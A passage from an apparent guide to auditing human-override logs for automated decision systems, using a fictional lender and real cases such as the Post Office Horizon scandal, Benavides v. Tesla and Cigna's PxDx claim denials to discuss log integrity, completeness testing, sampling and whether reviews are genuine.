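Zhao and colleagues also describe a truncation attack on an earlier system that stored its check codes unencrypted beside the entries. The intruder deletes the latest entries and restores the code from before they were added, so the shortened log passes the check. Nitro encrypts its stored codes so that an intruder can't reuse an old one. Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and it relies on another machine receiving the logs regularly.

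An auditor who wants to know whether an administrator touched Tarn Credit's override log may depend on system-call records. These can overflow, although reviewers could never make decisions fast enough to overload the override log itself. If the server discarded a system-call entry before signing it, the remaining entries would still pass the signature check, so the auditor should also ask how many entries the server dropped.

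### The Post Office and Horizon

In the Post Office case, records of what administrators did were missing or nearly empty. Fujitsu developed the Horizon accounting system for the branches of the British Post Office. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches and had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed. Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office relied on Horizon data to prosecute people who worked in its branches. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, and by the end of September 2026 some 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

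The High Court made the main findings on the records in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published among its evidence. The court found that software bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and it examined who could change a branch's accounts from outside the branch.

Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A transaction they inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. The Post Office could also insert transactions, but only by sending someone to the branch.

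Fujitsu had a special tool for inserting a balancing transaction. It had one documented use, to which the subpostmaster had consented. The judge called the argument over this tool a sideshow, because some staff had much wider powers. The experts on both sides agreed that anyone with the APPSUP role could do more or less anything. The entire support team had that role for many years, although Fujitsu's own documents recorded that they should not have it.

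One of the experts established that staff used APPSUP 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day, but hardly anyone could say what for. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. Even the later logs contained too little to be useful. Staff completed a fair number of the forms for authorising changes after the changes had been made, and the person who requested a change often monitored it too. Auditors from Ernst & Young reported weak controls in 2011.

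The High Court found that remote changes could materially affect a branch's accounts and in some instances had, though it did not find that they caused most of the shortfalls. The missing records also weakened the evidence about other accounts. Because nobody had recorded what the privileged users did, neither side could show that a particular account was free of their changes. The court also found that the Post Office had made misleading public statements because Fujitsu had kept the extent of its powers secret.

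Tamper-evident storage would have solved only part of this problem. If a Fujitsu employee inserted a transaction through a route the software treated as normal, the software would have chained, signed and anchored it like any other. A hash chain protects an entry from later changes, even if the entry was false from the start. The system also lacked a separate record of what each privileged user did, kept where those users could not access it. An auditor at Tarn Credit should ask the vendor for a list of every account that can write to the log, and for a separate record of this kind for each account.

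Which record the Post Office consulted also mattered. Horizon kept detailed audit data, including the keys that people pressed in the branch, but the Post Office often relied on Credence, a management system with a less complete copy. In October 2012, Credence appeared to show that the subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a bill payment of £76.09. The subpostmaster paid the money but denied making the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not made the reversal.

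The Post Office had to request audit data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds per request above an annual allowance. The judge thought the charge was no excuse for failing to consult the data in serious disputes. Tarn Credit may likewise offer its auditor a monthly spreadsheet of overrides because the vendor charges for access to the original log, in which case the auditor should ask for the original.

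The public inquiry has so far added more about the consequences than about the logs. Its first volume, from July 2025, deals with the human impact and compensation. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that managers should have known the system was faulty. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also says that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters may have weakened the court's view that the current version of Horizon is far more robust, but leaves the details to a later volume. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported that the rest of the inquiry's report would appear in September at the earliest.

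### Deleting personal data without destroying the proof

These protections make entries harder to remove, but the law sometimes requires a company to remove them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. People can also ask for erasure, though a company may refuse while it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. Tarn Credit's log contains data about its reviewers as well as its applicants. For example, reviewer R-14's entries show when R-14 was at work, how long each case took, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the system.

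A lawful deletion breaks the links in the simple hash chain, just as a dishonest one does. Tarn Credit can avoid this by building the chain from the fingerprints of the entries instead of their contents. If it then deletes the contents of case 4471 but keeps the fingerprint, all the later links will still verify. The auditor will see that an entry existed and that its contents are gone. To tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up, the auditor also needs a separate record of who authorised the deletion, when and why. That record must not repeat the deleted data.

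Beshane also warns that the remaining fingerprint can reveal contents that are easy to guess. Suppose an entry contained only a reviewer, a decision, a reason code and a time. With 20 reviewers, two decisions, ten codes and the 28,800 seconds of an eight-hour day, there are 11.52 million possible entries for a given date. An ordinary computer can calculate that many fingerprints in seconds and find the one that matches. Anyone with the old log could learn that R-14 had overridden a refusal at 10:15:45.

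The secret value that the software mixes in to prevent this should be long and random. It should also be different for each entry, so that Tarn Credit can delete it together with the entry's contents. Until it does, the auditor needs the secret to check the entry. If the whole log shared one secret, Tarn Credit would have to keep it for the other entries and could still use it to test guesses about the deleted one.

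Tarn Credit can't erase individual entries from write-once storage, backups and outside copies, so these need a different method. It can encrypt each entry with a separate key before making any copies, and later destroy that key. This makes every copy of the entry unreadable, provided nobody has a backup of the key. The chain still works if the software builds it from the encrypted text, as Schneier and Kelsey do. The keys would have to be random and independent of one another. Schneier and Kelsey's keys are unsuitable because each comes from the starting key A₀ by a fixed calculation, so anyone who still has A₀ can recreate a destroyed key.

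Part of their design does help protect reviewers. Each entry's key depends on its type, and the trusted machine can give someone the keys for certain types and withhold others. If Tarn Credit stored review times and decisions as separate types, a line manager could look up a loan decision without being able to read how quickly R-14 had made it.

Tarn Credit can also delete reviewers' identifying details in stages. If it removes R-14's name from the staff register some years after R-14 leaves, the entries still show that one reviewer made these decisions, and within what limits. An auditor could still find a reviewer who approved every case in four seconds, but could no longer interview that person. Removing the name makes identification harder but not impossible, because former colleagues might recognise R-14 from the shifts.

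Tarn Credit should calculate the figures it will need later, such as 57 overrides in 1,140 reviews, before it deletes the contents of any entries. If an auditor checks those figures against the entries and the company then anchors the figures, they remain usable after the personal data are gone.

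## Finding interventions that were never logged

Hash chains and outside anchors protect an override entry only after the software has written it. If a supervisor changes a decision by phone and nobody types it in, the log still passes every check for tampering. Tarn Credit could prove that nobody had altered its 57 override entries for March 2026 even if a dozen other overrides that month were never logged.

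An auditor testing completeness is looking for something that isn't in the log. A 1986 auditing interpretation, which the PCAOB withdrew for fiscal years beginning after mid-December 2010, describes the difficulty. Auditors can test most claims that a company makes about its accounts by examining items in the accounts, but to test completeness they have to consider what the company wrongly left out. Under the interpretation, management's written assurance is not enough, even combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's controls. Auditors who see a serious risk of omissions should look for figures that don't fit and test related populations in detail. For an override log, those populations include loan decisions, payments, complaints and staff rosters.

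### How interventions escape the log

The simplest reason an override goes unlogged is that someone made it outside the loan software. For example, a branch manager phones about a refused customer, a supervisor agrees to lend, and an administrator changes "refuse" to "approve" directly in the database. The software logs only actions taken through its own interface, so it doesn't record this edit. The only traces may be a call recording and an email.

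A reviewer can also get a different decision without an override, by changing the inputs. Suppose the system scores an applicant at 591, below Tarn Credit's minimum of 600. The reviewer raises the monthly income from €1,900 to €2,000 and rescores the case, then lowers the rent and rescores it again, this time getting 603. The system now recommends approval, the reviewer accepts, and the log shows that the reviewer agreed with the system. If Tarn Credit asks for a written reason for every override, some reviewers may find changing the inputs quicker than overriding openly.

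Sometimes an intervention is recorded in another system, such as the software that manages existing loans. An auditor who asks only for the scoring system's log won't receive that record.

An engineer might also disable logging during an update and forget to turn it back on, or keep only one record in ten to save storage. Sampling is reasonable for monitoring a server's speed, but at that rate it would leave Tarn Credit with records of about six of its 57 overrides. *ComplianceAtlas* treats missing event types, manual or sampled logging, and retention below six months as three separate gaps, which is useful because each needs a different fix. It detects them from companies' answers to questionnaires, so it would probably miss an outage that the company had not noticed.

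Entries can also expire before the audit. If the log starts at entry 24,000, the auditor should ask for the deletion authorisations and any surviving monthly totals.

Finally, the vendor may hold the record. In their November 2026 article *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and Ana Jankov warn that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the thresholds or later processing that shaped a result. If the vendor's support staff corrected a faulty score before it reached Tarn Credit, only the vendor's records would show that a person had intervened.

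### Gaps in the sequence

The quickest test is to look for gaps in the sequence numbers. If the entries for March run from 20,220 to 21,359, there should be 1,140 of them, and April should start at 21,360. A missing number may mean someone deleted an entry or a crash destroyed it. It may also be harmless, because many databases reserve a number before saving a record and don't reuse it if the save fails. The database's error log for that moment should show which happened.

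Unlogged overrides leave no gap in the record numbers, and neither does a logging outage, because numbering continues from the last record when logging resumes. Hourly entry counts are better for finding outages. Tarn Credit's reviewers produce about 50 records on a working day, so a Wednesday afternoon with none needs an explanation.

### Reconciling the log with final decisions

Reconciliation starts from the decisions instead of the log. For each of the 10,000 applications in March, the auditor compares the system's output with the final decision.

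The system's output and the final decision must come from separate records, the output from the scoring software and the decision from the letters sent and the bank's list of payments. If both came from the loan database, an administrator who had changed both fields would have left no difference to find. The comparison should include amounts, because cutting a loan from €8,000 to €7,500 is also a change. The auditor should first set aside cases in which an approved applicant withdrew.

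At Tarn Credit, 69 final decisions differ from the system's output.

| Route of the case | Cases | Outcome changed | With override entry | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a reviewer, review record exists | 1,140 | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Sent to a reviewer, no review record | 60 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Never sent to a reviewer | 8,800 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 69 | 57 | 12 |

The log therefore records 57 of the 69 changed outcomes, or 83%. When two sources of evidence are inconsistent, the PCAOB standard on audit evidence requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the matter and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. Here, the auditor would have to explain the 12 changed outcomes missing from the log.

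The decision was changed in nine (15%) of the 60 cases that Tarn Credit sent to reviewers but has no review records for, compared with 5% of the recorded reviews. If the software had lost 60 records at random, the auditor would expect about three changed decisions among them, and the chance of nine or more would be about three in a thousand. The reason these reviews weren't logged is probably connected with changing the decision. Perhaps reviewers phoned a supervisor about difficult cases and the supervisor decided them outside the software.

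To narrow this down, the auditor can sort the 60 cases by date and reviewer. If most fall on one afternoon, logging probably failed, and the high share of changes may only mean the desk had difficult cases that day. If most belong to one reviewer, the auditor should ask how that person works.

The remaining three cases never went to a reviewer. The system approved each loan, but the final decision was different, which suggests that someone edited the database directly. Someone at the review desk could also have stopped the loans during the 30-minute intervention window, but the stop button should have created a log entry. The database's transaction log, which lists changes to its tables, should show which account changed each case and when. A change made through the loan software's own account within the 30 minutes would suggest that the stop button was used but failed to log it.

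If reviewers or their supervisors made the nine changes, the override rate was 5.5% (66 of 1,200 cases), not 5%. The other 51 cases without review records ended as the system had recommended, and reconciliation can't show whether anyone looked at them.

### When the decision matches the output

The 83% is a share of changed outcomes, so it leaves out interventions that didn't change the outcome. If a supervisor granted a refused loan on Monday and a manager refused it again on Tuesday, two people intervened, but the final decision matches the system's output. Reconciliation can also miss cases where someone disregarded the output, because the final decision may still match it.

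Changed inputs are more worrying because they affect who gets a loan. In the example with the altered income, the last output and the final decision were both "approve", so reconciliation shows no mismatch. To catch this, Tarn Credit would have to keep every scoring run with its inputs, not only the last one. The auditor could then select cases scored more than once and compare the first output with the final decision.

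Some of these cases will be innocent, since reviewers correct typing errors in the same way. The payslip should show whether the first or last income figure was right. A cluster of rescored cases just above 600, with few just below, would suggest that reviewers were adjusting figures to reach the minimum. If the software had overwritten the earlier runs, the auditor could still compare the final inputs with the applicants' original documents for a sample of approvals.

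Some interventions leave no trace outside the log, so if they were never logged, no later test will find them reliably. The 1986 interpretation describes a similar problem at businesses that take mostly cash, such as casinos, where an auditor may be unable to reduce the risk of missing income to an acceptable level without relying on the business's own controls. A useful control for Tarn Credit would be to remove administrators' standing permission to edit loan decisions, so that each edit needs a second person's approval.

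### Tracing from outside documents

In tracing, an auditor starts with a document that mentions an intervention and looks for the matching log entry. Suppose an applicant complains that Tarn Credit refused a loan on 5 March and then phoned the next day to offer it after all. The log should show a reversal on 6 March. Call recordings, requests to IT support, refunds and corrected letters can also be starting points.

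When the usual documents don't exist, an auditor may be able to use other records. The *Audit Monitoring Review* from ACCA, the accountancy body, lists weaknesses in completeness testing. It suggests that if a client keeps no delivery notes or sales orders, the auditor could identify sales from goods leaving the warehouse. Similarly, if Tarn Credit didn't record its calls, the auditor could look for loans the company paid out after sending a refusal letter.

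A complaint about an override that has no log entry proves that the log is incomplete, but an auditor can't reliably estimate from complaints what share of overrides went unlogged. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who selects items for a particular characteristic can't project the results to the whole population. Complaints will also over-represent overrides that went against the applicant, because applicants rarely complain about those in their favour.

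### Comparing rosters with activity

The staff roster can reveal logging failures that affect one person. If R-14 worked a full shift on 18 March but has no review records, while colleagues have 15 each, the auditor should find out what R-14 was doing. R-14 might have been in training, working in another program, or doing ordinary reviews that the software failed to record.

The log may also contain entries from R-14's account during R-14's holiday, which suggest that someone else was using the account or that the roster is wrong. In either case, the log does not reliably show who intervened.

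Rosters also help with small approvals, which normally go out without human action. If the roster shows nobody at the review desk one Sunday, the auditor would expect no loans to be stopped that day. If someone did stop one, it would be worth tracing, especially if the log had no entry for it.

### Making test overrides

The auditor can also arrange test overrides and check whether they appear in the log. Tarn Credit would create dummy applications, marked so that no money goes out and the monthly figures exclude them. Staff would then change these cases by every available route: the review screen, the stop button, a supervisor's phone call, the software for existing loans and a direct edit to the database. Each change should produce a log entry with the right account, times and decisions.

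A few failures are worth including, such as a reviewer losing the connection just after clicking "approve" or two people opening the same case. If an entry is missing, the auditor has found a way for interventions to go unlogged and can look for real cases where the same thing happened.

A successful test is weaker evidence because it covers only the routes the auditor thought of, and a test in December can't establish that logging worked in March. The PCAOB standard also warns that people may perform a procedure differently when someone is observing them. Tarn Credit should therefore tell as few staff as possible which cases are tests.

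### How many interventions to check

The auditor doesn't need to sample Tarn Credit's March log, because all 69 changed outcomes can be checked and 17% are already known to lack entries. Sampling becomes useful once the company has fixed the causes of the missing entries and the auditor wants to test a longer period. The auditor can then draw the sample from interventions known from payments, calls and support requests.

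Suppose a share p of these interventions has no log entry. One chosen at random then has an entry with probability 1 − p, and n chosen at random all have entries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be small, so that a log with that many missing entries would be unlikely to pass. For a confidence level C, the required sample is:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.05, the result is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. If 59 randomly chosen interventions all have entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that under 5% are missing. To show with the same confidence that under 1% are missing, Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide to pass-fail tests, calculates a sample size of 298.07 and rounds it up to 299. A sample of 100 would be too small, because if 1 in 100 interventions had no entry, the sample would include none of them 37% of the time.

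"95% confident" describes how well the test works. If 5% of entries were missing, a sample of 59 would turn up none of them slightly less than one time in twenty. The chance that this particular log is good also depends on how likely a bad log was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

The formula assumes a large population. For a small one, ASTM's (2023) standard for samples that contain no failures uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the population shrinking as items are selected. If the auditor knew of only 100 interventions and wanted to rule out five or more missing entries, a sample of 45 would be enough.

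If even one of the 59 interventions lacks a log entry, the auditor can't claim that under 5% are missing. A test that allows one missing entry needs a sample of 93, and the auditor has to choose that test in advance. Adding interventions to the sample after a failure until the figures look better would make the stated confidence too high.

How the auditor builds the list of interventions to sample matters more than the sample-size calculation. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection, but an override that two people agreed in a corridor and never wrote down can't be on the list. Even if all 299 sampled interventions appear in the log, the result applies only to interventions that left a trace elsewhere, and those are probably more likely to have been logged.

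### Benavides v. Tesla

When a search fails to find an existing record, it can seem that the record never existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S, which had the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The car's data mattered partly because human control was in dispute. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator and had overridden the cruise control for at least 20 seconds before the crash.

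After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla searched for the snapshot from one crash. Tesla usually indexes a snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then distributes the files across its servers and indexes them by a trip ID. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it found some video and diagnostic data but neither ID, and it concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

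In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the full snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data within minutes on a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. The copy held a confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The car had marked its own version for deletion, as was standard after an upload. Tesla acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

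Tesla treated a failed search of its indexes as evidence that the car had sent nothing. If Tarn Credit's staff tell an auditor that an entry doesn't exist, the auditor should ask which identifiers they searched for and have them run the same search for an entry known to exist. The auditor should also check the reviewer's browser and the loan server. Like McGee's car, either may have kept a confirmation of receipt.

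The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and asked the court to rule against the company without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as proven defective. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a Tesla engineer that someone at the company had probably acted to delete its copy, but the judge found too little evidence of intent. She found that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and evaluating the data.

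A Florida judge reached a different conclusion about Tesla's conduct in another case that October. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of documents only days before a hearing on sanctions, and the judge found that it had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders from 2023. No one could have distinguished the two cases by the late records alone. For the same reason, an auditor who finds missing entries at Tarn Credit should report them without assuming that anyone hid them.

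In August 2025, the jury in the Benavides case found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. In its motion, which gives only its own side, Tesla says that the judge ruled its handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed consciousness of guilt about the alleged defects. Tesla also quotes the plaintiffs' own expert, who was not on the jury, as telling the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

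Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was urging the appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

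## Judging whether the entries show real human review

Once an auditor has found the missing entries and trusts the others, the last of the five questions is whether the reviewers exercised judgement. Tarn Credit's log provides review times, an override rate and written reasons. All three are easy to collect, but a careless review desk can produce much the same figures as a careful one.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

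The best-known dispute about review time concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process checks each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

In a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a former Cigna doctor described denying claims by clicking and submitting, and said it took "10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal records from 2022 showed that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director had denied 121,000.

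Patients then sued. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds, but it cites the article for both, so it is not an independent source. Multiplying the two figures gives 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, of review for all the doctors over two months.

Cigna (2024) called the article misleading and inflammatory, and argued that PxDx only identified claims the company had a right to deny. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it was used for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. Cigna gave its fullest account of the review in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could then approve the denial. It also called the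 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but did not offer another.

If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, the doctors spent 6,000 minutes in total on the 300,000 claims. If a proper check takes at least a minute, at most 6,000 claims, or 2%, could have had one, however the doctors divided their time. In general, the share of claims that took t seconds or longer cannot exceed 1.2/t. Both limits assume that the spreadsheets counted all of the doctors' time, including any reading they did before opening a batch.

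The average time per claim does not show how long the doctor spent on any particular one. A batch of 50 claims averaging 1.2 seconds each takes a minute, and the doctor could have spent 59 seconds on one claim and one second in total on the other 49. A patient therefore can't prove from the average alone that nobody read their claim. The average also doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a glance may be enough to see that a bill lacks a diagnosis code the policy requires.

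Cigna's best argument is that the thinking had already gone into the coverage policies, so the doctors needed little time to apply them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California considered a version of this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna replied that its doctors did use the system and sign the denials. Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan with this promise could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

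California law also allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to issue such denials. Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of this law, because doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. Since a judge must assume at that stage of a case that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the ruling establishes that such a review time would matter legally but leaves open whether Cigna's doctors worked that fast.

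Cigna won other parts of the motion. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their remaining claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that these three had no such letters. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not handled the three patients' insurance claims. An auditor would want to test whether there is a letter for every PxDx denial.

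The case is ongoing. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed a 29 October deadline for requesting class-action status. On 30 October, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members had asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million. Under the existing schedule, the trial would start in November 2027.

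Managers can also change review times by setting targets. A later ProPublica report, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, covered other kinds of review at Cigna. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for approving a procedure in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. One doctor, Day, recalled colleagues complaining that they could not review cases properly in four minutes. If reviewers have such a target, an average close to four minutes mostly shows that they are meeting it. An auditor should therefore ask for the targets along with the times.

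### Short reviews at Tarn Credit

In March 2026, 684 of Tarn Credit's 1,140 reviews closed within 10 seconds.

| Review time | Reviews | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 684 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Over 10 seconds | 456 | 55 | 12.1% |
| Total | 1,140 | 57 | 5.0% |

If overrides were equally common in short and long reviews, the short ones would contain about 34 of them instead of 2.

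Inattention would explain quick reviews with few overrides, because a reviewer who clicks "refuse" without reading will almost never find a mistake. Easy cases would explain them too. If an applicant has no income and three unpaid loans, ten seconds may be enough, and a sensible reviewer slows down only when something looks wrong, which is also when overrides happen.

The form itself adds to the pattern, because Tarn Credit asks for a written sentence with every override. If the reviewer has to write it before the system accepts the decision, an override can hardly take less than ten seconds, however quickly the reviewer decided. The auditor should look at the two overrides that were faster, because someone may have pasted the sentence.

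Hospital software may show an alert when a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another, and the doctor can accept or override it. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2016) used three years of log files to calculate how long 25,965 such alerts stayed on the screen. The median was 8 seconds, and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes. The 82-minute alert probably stayed open because someone left the screen, rather than because they were thinking carefully. The ten most frequent alerts closed faster than those that appeared only once. Perhaps doctors had stopped reading the common alerts, or perhaps they already knew what the alerts contained; the times fit both explanations.

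An auditor needs other information to separate the two explanations at Tarn Credit, and the applicants' scores are a good place to start. If short reviews are mostly of applicants who scored around 400, far below the minimum of 600, those cases are probably easy. If short reviews are just as common for applicants who scored 595, the reviewers are probably not adjusting their effort to the case.

The list of documents opened is more direct evidence. A reviewer who opened none broke Tarn Credit's rule on checking them, even if the refusal was right. The auditor can also time the task. If it takes 12 seconds to open and read a payslip, a reviewer who finished in 10 seconds can't have read one, though clock errors might account for a second or two.

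Review time is therefore most useful for showing that a required step did not happen, because a very short review may not have left time for it. A long review time does not show that the step was done, since reviewer R-14 may have been on the phone.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers at Tarn Credit each see 200 recommended refusals, 20 of which are wrong because the applicants' documents meet the lending rules. Each reviewer overrides 10.

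| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 10 | 1 |
| New errors added | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions left | 10 | 28 |
| Override rate in the log | 5% | 5% |

Reviewer A halves the number of errors. Reviewer B leaves 28 errors, 19 missed and 9 added, which is more than the system would have made alone. Overriding ten cases at random would, on average, give the same result as reviewer B, because one recommendation in ten was wrong.

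If the system makes E errors and a reviewer makes O overrides, c of which are correct, then the number of wrong decisions left is:

E − c + (O − c) = E + O − 2c

For reviewer A this is 20 + 10 − 20 = 10, and for reviewer B it is 20 + 10 − 2 = 28. Reviewing reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The log records O but not E or c, so calculations from the log alone will not distinguish the two reviewers.

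Two kinds of drug alert can have almost the same override rate but differ widely in how often the overrides are appropriate. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 78.0% of the alerts about dosing for patients with kidney problems and 77.4% of those about allergies. The researchers judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

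An auditor who knows roughly how often the system is wrong can still use the override rate to look for problems in the reviews. If earlier tests suggest that 1% of Tarn Credit's recommended refusals are wrong, 1,140 reviews should include about 11 errors, so at least 46 of the 57 overrides would be mistakes. If the tests suggest that 20% are wrong, there should be about 228 errors, and the reviewers must be missing most of them. If the system made no errors, an override rate of zero would be correct.

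The auditor also needs a usable definition of "wrong". Whether the decision followed Tarn Credit's lending rules, given the documents available that day, is a better test than whether the borrower repaid. Repayment is a poor test partly because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Why a quota would spoil the measure

Requiring a minimum override rate, such as 5%, would not help a regulator or manager detect rubber-stamping in the example, because both reviewers would meet it. A reviewer whose 200 recommendations were all correct would have to override ten of them to comply.

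If reviewers had to override at least 5% of decisions, they would probably choose the least troublesome cases, such as borderline applications, or cut a loan by €100 if changing the amount counted as an override. After a few months every reviewer would be at about 5%, and the auditor could no longer learn anything from differences between their rates. A maximum rate would also distort the log, since reviewers near the limit would let errors through.

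Reviewers can be under pressure even without a written quota. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers who used a risk score to screen reports of child maltreatment, and found that organisational pressures and incentives were among the factors affecting how much they relied on it. At Cigna, according to ProPublica, medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. An auditor should read Tarn Credit's bonus rules and the monthly figures that managers send to reviewers.

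### Planted errors and blind second reviews

Tarn Credit can test whether reviewers notice errors by creating dummy applications that meet the lending rules, having the system recommend refusal, and mixing them into the ordinary queue. These are separate from the dummy cases that test whether the log works. If each reviewer received 20 planted errors, reviewer A would catch about ten and reviewer B about one.

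A small test gives only an imprecise detection rate. If the desk catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A desk that catches every payslip with an extra zero on the salary may still miss a harder error, such as a missing second job. If Tarn Credit plants too many errors, reviewers will be more alert than usual. The test should also include dummy cases where refusal is correct, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every planted error.

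In a blind second review, a second person decides a real case from the documents without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose Tarn Credit does this for all 57 overrides and for 200 of the 1,083 acceptances, chosen at random. The second reviewers agree with 40 of the overrides and find that 6 of the 200 accepted refusals were wrong. That 3% error rate would mean about 32 missed errors among all the acceptances, so the first reviewers would have caught 40 of about 72 errors, or 56%.

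That estimate is rough. The 95% interval for 6 in 200 is about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the reviewers may have missed between 12 and 69 errors, which means they caught between 37% and 77% of the errors. The second reviewers can be wrong too, so a third person should settle disagreements.

The review has to be blind because people tend to defer to a decision already on the file. One of ProPublica's cases is consistent with this. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, and the second doctor may have reached the same view independently.

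Appeals are a less reliable check than a random sample because so few people make them. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, while the complaint uses a figure of roughly 0.2% from a study of a wider insurance market. ProPublica also reported a figure from a congressional letter to Cigna, which stated that about 80% of certain denials of advance approval for treatment were overturned. Those were not PxDx denials, and the letter was cautious about the comparison. Like complaints, appeals are not a random sample, so their success rate can't be applied to people who didn't appeal.

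### When the child-welfare scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a large version of the planted-error test. Hotline workers there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, and workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

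The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but the details of the call and the family's records evidently gave them reason to doubt some of the scores. The researchers could not have learned this from an override rate, because they needed the corrected scores to tell which of the overridden scores were faulty. "Wrong" here means different from the score the software should have produced, though even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family.

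Tarn Credit's auditor could use the same method. If the vendor discovers in June that the software has been missing second salaries since February, it can rerun the old cases with the fault corrected. If reviewers overrode the faulty recommendations far more often than the sound ones, they were probably reading the files. This works only if the log still contains the original outputs and the system version.

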